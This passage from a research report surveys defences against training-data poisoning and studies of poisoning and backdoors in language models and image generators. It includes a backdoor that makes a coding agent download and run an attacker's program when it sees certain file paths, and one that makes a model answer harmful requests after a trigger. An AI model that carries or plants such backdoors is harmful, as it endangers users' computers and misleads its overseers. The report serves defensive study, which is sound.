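Hammoudeh and Lowd report that in tests on images, speech and text, their detection method often found every poisoned example without flagging any clean ones. They also report that it worked against an attacker who had optimised the poisoned examples to evade it. Removing the flagged examples and retraining undoes the attack with little effect on other predictions.

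The developer has to save weights during training and decide which predictions to examine. The choice is easy after someone has complained about a wrong answer. Before then, the developer could start with the inputs that are easiest to poison, but would miss an attack on any input they didn't check.

### A vote among separately trained models

The defences described so far can fail against new attacks. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee that holds regardless of what the poisoned examples look like or how they are labelled. The method splits the training set into separate parts, trains one sub-model on each, and has the sub-models vote on every input. A poisoned example added to the training set ends up in only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

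Suppose that 32 of 50 sub-models classify a picture as a frog, 11 as a ship and 7 as something else. "Frog" leads by 21 votes. At worst, each added example turns one vote for "frog" into a vote for "ship" and shortens the lead by two. After ten poisoned examples, "frog" still wins by 22 votes to 21, and the eleventh could reverse the result. In general, if $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the top two labels, the prediction survives

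$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

added examples, or one fewer if the lead is even and the rule for ties favours the runner-up.

Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it may remove the original from one part and put the new version in another. A lead of 21 is therefore safe against only five altered examples.

The guarantee holds only if each example is assigned to a part of the training data based on that example alone. Levine and Feizi assign images by the sum of their pixel values. Training must also be repeatable, so they sort the examples and fix the random numbers in advance. The developer can calculate the guarantee without a clean training set, because it covers removing examples as well as adding them. If the votes from possibly poisoned data have a lead of 21, removing up to ten added examples would not change the answer. The answer may still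 be wrong, but the guarantee rules out those added examples as the cause.

Sub-models trained on small parts of the data are much less accurate. The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed examples at which half of all test images are still both correctly classified and protected.

| Dataset | Sub-models | Accuracy of one sub-model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
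|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

In EPIC's tests on CIFAR-10, 50 sub-models were about 25 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended network. They protect half of the test images against nine added training images or four altered ones, but the attacks in this report typically alter 500. The largest possible guarantee is half the number of sub-models, so using more raises that limit but leaves each with fewer images to learn from. Handwritten digits are simple enough that 50 examples per sub-model still produce a useful vote.

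The loss of accuracy is much smaller if the attacker can change only labels. All the sub-models can then learn features from every image and use separate sets of labels only to train the final layer. With 1,000 sub-models, this version classified 89.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its predictions for half of the test images were guaranteed to withstand 392 wrong labels. It gives no guarantee against clean-label attacks, because an altered image would affect the features used by every sub-model.

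Voting also protects against backdoors if the trigger doesn't work on a model trained without poison, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends voting with Finite Aggregation, which improves the guarantees by using each training example in several sub-models.

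### How much poison any defence can tolerate

If a developer needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input reliably, a training set of $N$ examples is enough to train $N/n$ reliable sub-models, and an attacker has to corrupt about half of those sub-models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of $N/n$ poisoned examples. If so, partition aggregation is already optimal up to a constant factor, as long as the sub-models learn from as few examples as possible.

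A simple case shows why there might be such a limit. Suppose that only one training example in 1,000 resembles the target closely enough to reveal its label. The developer needs about 1,000 examples to find one, and a training set of 50,000 contains about 50. If an attacker adds 50 similar examples with the wrong label, the developer cannot tell which label is right.

Learning theorists have proved related limits for a precisely defined attack, described in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025). The training set and the target are random draws from the same source. The attacker sees both and replaces up to a fraction $q$ of the training examples, including their labels. The developer then trains a classifier on the result. The error rate is the share of random targets that are misclassified when the attacker can prepare different poison for each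 one.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody reported in 2021 that if $q$ shrinks to zero as the training set grows, any type of classifier that a developer can learn from clean data remains learnable under this attack.

In 2022, Hanneke and colleagues showed that, for a fixed $q$, the lowest error rate a developer can guarantee is of the order of $Vq$, where $V$ is the VC dimension, the measure of a classifier's flexibility introduced earlier. The result assumes that some classifier of the chosen type labels every input correctly. With $V=10$ and five poisoned examples in 50,000 (0.01%), the attacker can make the classifier fail on about 0.1% of targets, ignoring constant factors.

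This agrees with the conjecture. Learning a classifier with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $V/\varepsilon$ clean examples, so the conjecture allows a poisoning fraction $q$ of about $\varepsilon/V$, which gives $\varepsilon=Vq$. For a large neural network, $V$ can be in the millions, so the formula gives an error rate above 100% even for very small poisoning fractions and guarantees no protection.

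### Why randomness helps

Often no classifier is perfect, for example because two people would label the same picture differently. Hanneke and colleagues proved that in this case, an attacker can push the error rate of any deterministic learning method (one that always produces the same classifier from the same data) close to 100% by poisoning a small fraction of the training data.

Coin tosses illustrate the problem of poisoning aimed at a single input. The training set consists of past tosses of a fair coin, and the developer has to predict one further toss, whose result the attacker already knows. Suppose there are 10,000 past tosses and the developer predicts whichever side came up more often. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so by changing 100 tosses (1%), the attacker can nearly always make the wrong side the majority. The developer's prediction is therefore wrong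 about 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A developer can avoid this by making the prediction change gradually. For example, they might always predict tails if at most 40% of past tosses were heads, and always predict heads if at least 60% were. In between, they would choose at random, with the probability of predicting heads rising steadily from 0 to 1. Changing 1% of the tosses then shifts that probability by only 5 percentage points, so the error rate for a fair coin rises from 50% to 55%.

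Even without an attacker, the gradual rule makes some extra error because it sometimes predicts the less likely side of a biased coin. If the probability rises over a range of width $w$, this error is on the order of $w$, and an attacker can add about $q/w$. The total extra error is smallest when $w$ is about $\sqrt q$, where it is also about $\sqrt q$.

Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the general limit has the same form. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the lowest extra error a developer can guarantee over the best classifier of the chosen type is about $\sqrt{Vq}$. With $V=10$ and $q=0.01\%$, that is about 3%, or thirty times the error rate when a perfect classifier exists.

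One learning method picks a classifier at random, making classifiers with more training errors exponentially less likely, so a few poisoned examples can change the probabilities only slightly. The idea comes from differential privacy, the theory behind DP-SGD, which also limits how much any one example can affect the result.

The developer doesn't have to keep the random choices secret. In the coin example, the developer could pick a threshold at random between 40% and 60% and predict heads if the share of heads is above it. An attacker who knows the threshold can change the prediction to the one they want only if the share of heads is within one percentage point of the threshold, on the side that gives the opposite prediction. This happens 5% of the time, so the attacker gains no more than before. The guarantee holds only if the coin's bias is fixed before the developer picks the threshold.

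Collecting more data does not help if the attacker can always poison the same fraction $q$ of it. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that every learning method has some data source for which the extra error returns to about $\sqrt{Vq}$ at infinitely many training-set sizes. But if the attacker can poison only a fixed number of examples, $q$ falls as the training set grows, and so does the smallest extra error the developer can guarantee.

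## Single prompts and single facts in generative models

An attack on an image classifier can target one fixed photograph, but people can ask a language model for the capital of France in hundreds of ways. If an attacker changes the answer to one exact question, anyone who words it differently may still get the right answer. To make the false answer appear however people ask, the attacker has to make the change generalize across wordings, even though the attack concerns a single fact.

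A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each one at random from the more likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A classifier either gives the target input the attacker's label or doesn't, but a poisoned language model might give the attacker's answer in one attempt out of thirty, and researchers have to decide whether to count that as a success.

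| What the attacker targets | Prompts that should change | Prompts that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| One exact prompt | That string of text | All others, including paraphrases |
| One fact | Any question or task that depends on the fact | Questions about other facts |
| One concept | Any prompt about it, such as any request for a picture of a dog | Prompts about other concepts |
| A trigger | Any prompt that contains the trigger | The same prompts without it |

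Only an attack on one exact prompt is targeted poisoning in the strict sense. Attacks on a fact or a concept are closer to subpopulation poisoning, because the attacker can't list all the affected prompts in advance.

### A secret prompt and its answer

The simplest way to make a model give a chosen answer to one prompt is to put both in its training text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models such a pair without including the pair in the training text. The method is meant to let the owner of a dataset find out whether a company has trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one to ten random tokens, then adds poisoned passages to the dataset. If the company's model later answers the secret prompt with the secret response, it has almost certainly learned from those passages.

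The method is gradient matching, as in the attacks on images. If $x$ is the secret prompt, $y$ the response and $p$ a poisoned passage, the owner looks for the passage that maximises

$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x),\ \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(p)\big),$$

so that training on the passage moves the weights in the direction that would also teach the pair. Pixels can change by small amounts, but words can't. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore replaced each token of the passage with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, followed the gradient to adjust the mixture, and drew actual tokens from the result.

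They trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens. In a test with four secret pairs and a 360-million-weight model, the poisoned passages made up 0.003% of the tokens, or about 300 passages of 512 tokens each. The probability that a model that had never seen the passages would match the secret responses this well is about $10^{-14}$. This is strong evidence that the model had learned the pairs, but it doesn't show how often the model would write the response, because the test counts a response token as correct if it is among the model's most likely next tokens, with cut-offs of up to 20.

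The learned response seems to be tied closely to the secret prompt. In Bouaziz and colleagues' printed examples, the model gives the secret response to that prompt but not to ordinary text, random characters or other random tokens. Changing only a few of the prompt's tokens would be a harder test, because a different random string has almost nothing in common with the secret prompt.

The training text never contains the whole pair, but it can contain pieces of it. Words from the end of one secret sequence, such as "fulfil" and "Walter", recur in the poisoned passage printed next to it. Shared words alone don't explain the result, because a simpler attack that only placed pairs of prompt and response tokens in random text did no better than $10^{-4}$. The poisoned passages are incoherent, and a standard quality filter rated all of them low quality.

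### One false fact in many wordings

A false fact has to compete with what the model has already learned, unlike the answer to a meaningless prompt, which clean text never contradicts. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, measured this competition in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They continued training the models on statements about 52 well-known facts, written in styles from social media posts to encyclopedia entries, and varied the share of false statements.

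With 10% false statements, the models favoured the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases. When half the statements were false, the rate was 27% to 33%, so the models still usually favoured the true answer. The rate rose above 55% only when at least 90% of the statements were false. These proportions of false statements can't be compared with fractions of a web-sized training set, because the models were trained only on statements about the 52 facts. Answers tended to change suddenly after long stable stretches of training, much as the patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 appeared suddenly once there were enough poisoned images.

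Some of the false answers carried over to different types of question. One model learned to say that hockey players hit a "ball" instead of a puck, and it gave this answer both to a direct question and in a true-or-false format. The model often failed to follow instructions to answer yes or no or to use a fixed data format, which makes those results harder to interpret. The false answers carried over imperfectly to other languages.

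In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, one false fact at a time, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They fine-tuned it on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, all written by another language model as if the fact were true. The model typically began to accept the fact somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The researchers controlled the whole process, so the result shows what it takes to change one fact, not what an outsider could achieve.

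As with images, some targets are much easier to attack than others. False claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, needed more documents than believable false claims about recent events. Across 24 facts, the probability the original model gave to the false version explained around 60% of the variation in most tests. Ergodic prediction accuracy explained much less of the variation in attacks on images. But Churina and colleagues, who used only believable false answers, found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, so familiarity alone does not protect a fact.

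### Answering a question and using the answer

A model that says cakes bake at 450°F may not use that number when it writes code for a smart oven. Slocum and colleagues tested this by varying the diversity of the training documents while keeping their number at 40,000. On direct questions, paraphrases of a single text worked about as well as varied documents. On indirect tasks, such as estimating a bakery's oven maintenance costs, varied documents worked much better. This is probably because paraphrases share their wording and context as well as the fact, so the model can fit them without linking the fact to anything else.

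Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a large gap between how models answer questions about a fact and how they use that fact in a task. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 for each targeted country. They then used the models in a guessing game with eight cities on the board. A fixed rule picks the capital from the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The rule can correct any single wrong answer. To separate the effect of the falsehoods from that of extra training, they trained a second copy of each model on true statements in the same positions.

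| Model | False capital preferred in direct tests | False capital picked in game, true / false training | Game accuracy, true / false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 100% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 97.2% | 1.8% / 4.9% | 91.4% / 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |

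All eight models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct tests, but false training added only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points to the share of games it won. The game is a strict test because error correction lets the false card win only if several answers point to it. But the gap between the direct tests and the game was present even before error correction. On a single question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on the truth.

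The results are compatible with those of Slocum and colleagues. In the small Qwen runs, Tian and Rizoiu used only five sentence patterns for capitals, and the direct tests also asked the model to complete short statements. The models may have learned how such sentences end without learning much about France. False statements made up about 35% of the training tokens in those runs, which is a very high dose, so repetition can't make up for a lack of variety. But the two studies also differ in model size and tasks, and either difference could explain part of the gap in results.

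A correct direct answer can also hide a change. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but its preference in those cases had almost vanished. The same model accounted for 26 of the 63 games that changed from the true capital to the false one.

A second experiment used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of them charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as 183 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 short passages based on such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens, and prompted it for summaries and briefings about the fires. The claim of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and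 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers included the number 183, so searching a model's answers for the false number would miss much of the false story. In a follow-up, the model also learned the arrest claim from passages that mentioned arrests but gave the correct number, 24.

### Effects on other facts

Teaching a model one false fact can lower its accuracy elsewhere, but the drop may come from the extra training rather than the falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu tested a model with 9 billion weights on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects. After training on false capitals, the model scored 4.39 percentage points lower than the original, but only 0.31 points lower than a copy trained on the true capitals. The smaller difference could be due to chance. Since few MMLU questions are about capitals, the test would probably miss errors confined to closely related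 facts.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained models with 8 billion weights on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. They then asked the models whether unrelated people, places and things were real or fictional, including well-known fictional ones such as Hogwarts and names the researchers had made up. The training weakened the models' ability to tell real from invented, but their scores on three standard benchmarks changed no more than chance would explain, so ordinary accuracy tests can miss this kind of side effect.

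Slocum and colleagues also had to keep the model from bringing up the false fact in answers to unrelated questions, which it tended to do when they trained it only on documents about that fact. They reduced this tendency by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and putting a marker in front of every document about the false fact.

### One concept in an image generator

A concept is the natural target in a model that generates pictures from text. Nightshade, an attack that Shawn Shan and colleagues published in 2023, makes a generator draw the wrong thing for a word such as "dog". Its poisoned images look like dogs and have matching captions, but their features resemble those of something else, such as a cat, as in feature collision. Fewer than 100 of them could corrupt a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used generator, and the effect spread to related concepts. Shan and colleagues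 point out that a generator may learn from billions of images but only thousands for any one concept, so a small number of poisoned images can make up a noticeable share of those for that concept.

The difficulty of attacking a generator also depends on the pictures used. Xu and colleagues hid the style of one picture inside another, so that a generator would learn the style of *The Starry Night* from an image that looked like a watercolour. This worked when the watercolour showed the same riverside scene as the hidden picture. As they blurred the watercolour, the characteristic swirls faded from the generated pictures, and with strong blurring the generator learned nothing useful. The attack also failed when the hidden picture had a much simpler layout. These are single examples without success rates, so they don't show how much the difficulty varies.

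### Triggers that work in any prompt

Souly and colleagues, whose 250 poisoned documents made models of every size they tested produce gibberish, also checked how exact the trigger has to be. They trained a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, then tested it with a similar-looking phrase. The model kept writing English, so it had learned to respond to that particular trigger rather than to any odd phrase. They got similar results when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their fraction of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

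The 250 documents have to reach the model's training data, and developers filter web text before training on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public discussion areas on websites as a route for poisoned text and introduces a method for estimating how much of it survives crawling and filtering.

A more serious backdoor makes an AI agent run a harmful command on its user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted one meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's web address. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from about 500,000 poisoned documents. They then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data.

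One version of the attack used a rare string as the trigger. The other used any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the computers of people who work with Anthropic. The second version is subpopulation poisoning by this report's definitions, because nobody has to add anything to the prompt to trigger it.

| Weights | Rare string | File path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
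| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contains the harmful command. An agent that issued the command in 8% of its attempts at every prompt would score about 93%, so the 92.7% isn't the chance that a single request produces the command. By the same calculation, a score of 10.5% could come from an agent that issued the command in roughly one attempt in 300. This measure suits an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but the figures can't be compared directly with the success rates for image classifiers.

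The agents had learned a general rule about the paths. In a test after the first stage of clean training, the largest model scored 92.0% on paths that were not in the poisoned documents and 92.2% on paths that were. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose produced the 92.7% result, while example conversations showing an agent following it produced 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations easily overwrites a learned pattern of response but doesn't correct a false belief.

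With the rare string as the trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005%) still made the largest model produce the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with none when the trigger was absent. That figure comes from a single training run. Souly and colleagues planted far more reliable backdoors with a tenth as many documents, perhaps because producing gibberish is easier to learn than producing a specific command, and because their models didn't go through several stages of clean training before the test.

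### Whether one target is still easier than a rule

In image classifiers, and even more clearly in CLIP, changing the answer for one input usually took fewer poisoned examples than planting a backdoor. But in published studies of language models, planting a false fact took thousands of documents, while a backdoor trigger that works in any text took 250. This isn't a controlled comparison, because one study fine-tuned a finished model and the other trained models from scratch to do something quite different.

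There is still good reason to expect the reversal. A trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so clean training does little to make the model unlearn it. Many clean documents state a well-known fact correctly, and training on them counteracts the poison. Clean data hindered attacks on image classifiers in the same way. The secret prompts of Bouaziz and colleagues fit this explanation, since about 75 poisoned passages per pair were enough for a prompt that clean text never contains. The number of poisoned examples an attack needs seems to depend more on how much of the clean data contradicts it than on how many prompts it covers.

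The distinction between a stored answer and a rule is harder to apply to facts. A classifier's stored error affects the target and its near copies, which an evaluator can test directly. A false fact can determine the answer to every direct question and still have little effect on decisions. After a developer tries to repair the model, the reverse can happen, and the model answers direct questions correctly but still makes wrong decisions. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on text in which false capitals replaced the true ones, then trained them on the truth. The models again preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct tests, but they got only 10.8% of the games right, slightly worse than guessing. Models that received the same correction without ever seeing the false statements got 88.4% right.

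Few of the lost games ended with the false capital as the answer. The models had mostly stopped giving informative answers to the yes-or-no questions, so the false fact was gone but other damage remained. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, the corrected models still got 82.7% of the games right. That milder result is more relevant to poisoned web text, because someone who posts false statements online can't delete the true ones.
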